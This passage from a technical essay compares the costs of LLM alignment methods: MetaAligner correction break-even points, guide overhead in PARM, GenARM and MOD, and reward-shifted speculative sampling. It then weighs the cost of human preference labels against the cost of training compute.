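If a 7B correction model writes 1,000 words a second on one GPU by working on many answers at once, and each answer has 300 words, it corrects 12,000 answers an hour. The table applies this rate to MetaAligner-7B's training hours. This assumes that training a 70B model takes ten times as long as training a 7B model, and that both training and correction use the same kind of GPU.

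| Receiving models | Method replaced | GPU hours saved | Break-even answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 7B model | Target scores in the prompt | 4.7 | 56,000 |
| One 7B model | RLHF on a weighted sum | 1,650 | 20 million |
| Ten 7B models | Target scores in the prompt | 2,231 | 27 million in total |
| Ten 7B models | RLHF on a weighted sum | 18,680 | 224 million in total |
| One 70B model | Target scores in the prompt | 2,231 | 27 million |

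A company with one 7B model and 2,000 answers a day would use up the saving over target scores in four weeks. With ten such models and the same total number of answers, the saving would last 37 years. A public service that writes a million answers a day would use up that larger saving in a month. The break-even point is proportional to the correction model's assumed speed, so a model running at a tenth of that speed would break even after a tenth as many answers.

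The calculation also treats the methods as equally good, although MetaAligner-7B scored higher than the methods it replaces. A developer might accept the running cost to get better answers. A developer who expects heavy use can also train the receiving model on the corrections, which removes the running cost but requires another training run.

Falling prices favour correction. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that recent reinforcement learning makes models more expensive to run, and that this burden lasts because the cost recurs with every use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. If the cost of correcting an answer halved every year and use stayed constant, the total would never exceed twice the first year's cost. But use may grow, and a developer who replaces the receiving model every year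 would also pay less for each new training run.

### What a guide adds to each word

A guide also runs beside the receiving model, but it adds computation for each word generated. Assuming again that compute is proportional to model size, a 7B guide adds about 11% to the compute of a 65B model, and a 1.1B guide adds about 16% to that of a 7B model. With three criteria, GenARM's separate guides would add 47%, and the full-size tuned models in the original version of MOD would triple the compute.

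Lin and colleagues timed three methods on one NVIDIA A40 GPU, using 1.1B-parameter guides for three criteria. Llama-2-7B-Chat took 38.96 seconds to write 512 tokens under PARM, 48.39 seconds under GenARM and 58.98 seconds under the small-model variant of MOD. PARM was 1.24 times as fast as GenARM, although Lin and colleagues describe it as faster by a factor equal to the number of criteria, which would be three here. The speedup was smaller because running the receiving model takes most of the time.

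The reported times don't include a run without a guide, but they allow an estimate. PARM runs one guide and GenARM runs three. GenARM takes 9.4 seconds longer, or 4.7 seconds per extra guide. Subtracting 4.7 seconds from PARM's time leaves about 34 seconds for the receiving model alone. PARM would then add 14% to that time and GenARM 41%, close to what we would expect from the sizes of the models.

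In *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) reduce the computation that guidance requires by modifying speculative sampling, a technique for speeding up large models. In ordinary speculative sampling, a small model drafts several words and the large model checks them all in one pass. The software then keeps or replaces the drafted words so that the result follows the large model's own probabilities.

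Li and colleagues train the small model on preferences first. Let P be the large model's probability for a word, T the tuned small model's and U the small model's before preference training. The method repeats four steps:

1. The tuned small model drafts the next few words.
2. The large model computes P for all of them at once.
3. The software keeps each word with probability P / U, or always if P is larger than U.
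4. At the first word it rejects, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to T × (P / U − 1), counting negative values as zero, and drafting starts again from there.

Ordinary speculative sampling divides P by T in the third step, which removes the small model's preferences, while dividing by U keeps them. Suppose there are two possible words. U gives them 50% each, T gives the first 80%, and P gives the first 40%. The small model drafts the first word 80% of the time and the software keeps it in 80% of those cases, so it appears 64% of the time.

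Li and colleagues prove that their method matches the ideal aligned model if the small model is well aligned. For single words, the match is exact only when the products P × T / U add up to one. In the example they add up to 0.88, and rescaling them would give the first word 73% instead of 64%.

The table gives the time per answer in seconds, with the average score from a separate reward model in brackets. Answers had at most 128 tokens. Best-of-N used ten answers for Llama and five for the OPT models.

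| Large model | Small model | No guidance | Best-of-N | Shifted speculative sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5B | 6.5 (5.63) | 58.0 (6.37) | 10.7 (6.14) |
| OPT-6.7B | 125M | 5.5 (3.21) | 22.7 (3.28) | 7.8 (3.88) |
| OPT-13B | 350M | 9.5 (3.13) | 69.4 (3.49) | 13.6 (4.06) |

On Llama, the method achieved 69% of best-of-ten's gain in 8% of the extra time. It was still 42% to 65% slower than generating text without guidance. The software may cause part of this delay, since ordinary speculative sampling, which is meant to save time, was also slower than normal generation on Llama (7.6 seconds). Li and colleagues warn that the method depends on how well developers tune the small model, and that a small model aligned for one task may not work on others.

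### Whether labels or compute cost more

Human-produced data usually costs far more than the training compute that a correction model saves. Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000 over six weeks. Developers discard part of the early batches, and Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data likely never contributes to a final model. At an assumed $2 per GPU hour, MetaAligner-7B saves about $4,500 in training compute across ten models compared with target scores in the prompt, and about $37,000 compared with RLHF.

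The cost of labels depends heavily on who writes them. Ji and colleagues paid their annotators in Beijing an average of $8.02 to $9.07 an hour. People wrote roughly 13,500 corrections for Aligner, and if each took ten minutes, they cost about $19,000 in wages. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that attorneys who teach and grade models earn up to $400 an hour. At that rate, the same hours would cost $900,000.

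In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang compared the 2024 revenue of large data-labelling companies with the compute cost of that year's leading models, and found that labelling cost about 3.1 times as much. They also estimate that the 140,000 training examples for the reasoning model MiniMax-M1 would have cost $14 million, compared with $500,000 for compute. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, they estimate $60,000 for 600 examples and $360 for compute.

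Both examples assume that a person produced each item for $100, and MiniMax does not give its labelling costs. Data would cost as much as compute at about $3.60 per item for MiniMax-M1 and $0.60 for SkyRL-SQL. Data written by models could plausibly be that cheap. *The Economics of Alignment*, a blog post based on figures for Llama 2, estimates that preference labels from a model cost 11 to 26 times less than human ones. Lambert notes that many new teams avoid human data and use AI feedback or existing reward models. For these teams, compute can cost more than data.

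Zhu and Kang also count only the compute for final training runs, which leaves out experiments, data centres and the cost of serving users. Once these are included, compute accounts for most of the spending. Mercor, which hires experts to train and evaluate models, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers together spend about $500 million a year with American labelling companies. By comparison, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute commitments alone at roughly $800 billion, which would be $80 billion a year even if spread over ten years.

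Developers have also shifted from buying labels to buying tasks, simulated working environments and programs that check results, according to *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网. Sellers ask 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's behaviour, and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of work.

Tasks with automatic checks are easier to reuse than preference labels because they contain no model answers that could go out of date, and any later model can attempt them afresh. But automatic checks can test whether code runs, not whether a refusal was justified, so criteria such as harmlessness still require preference labels or a judge that applies a written standard.
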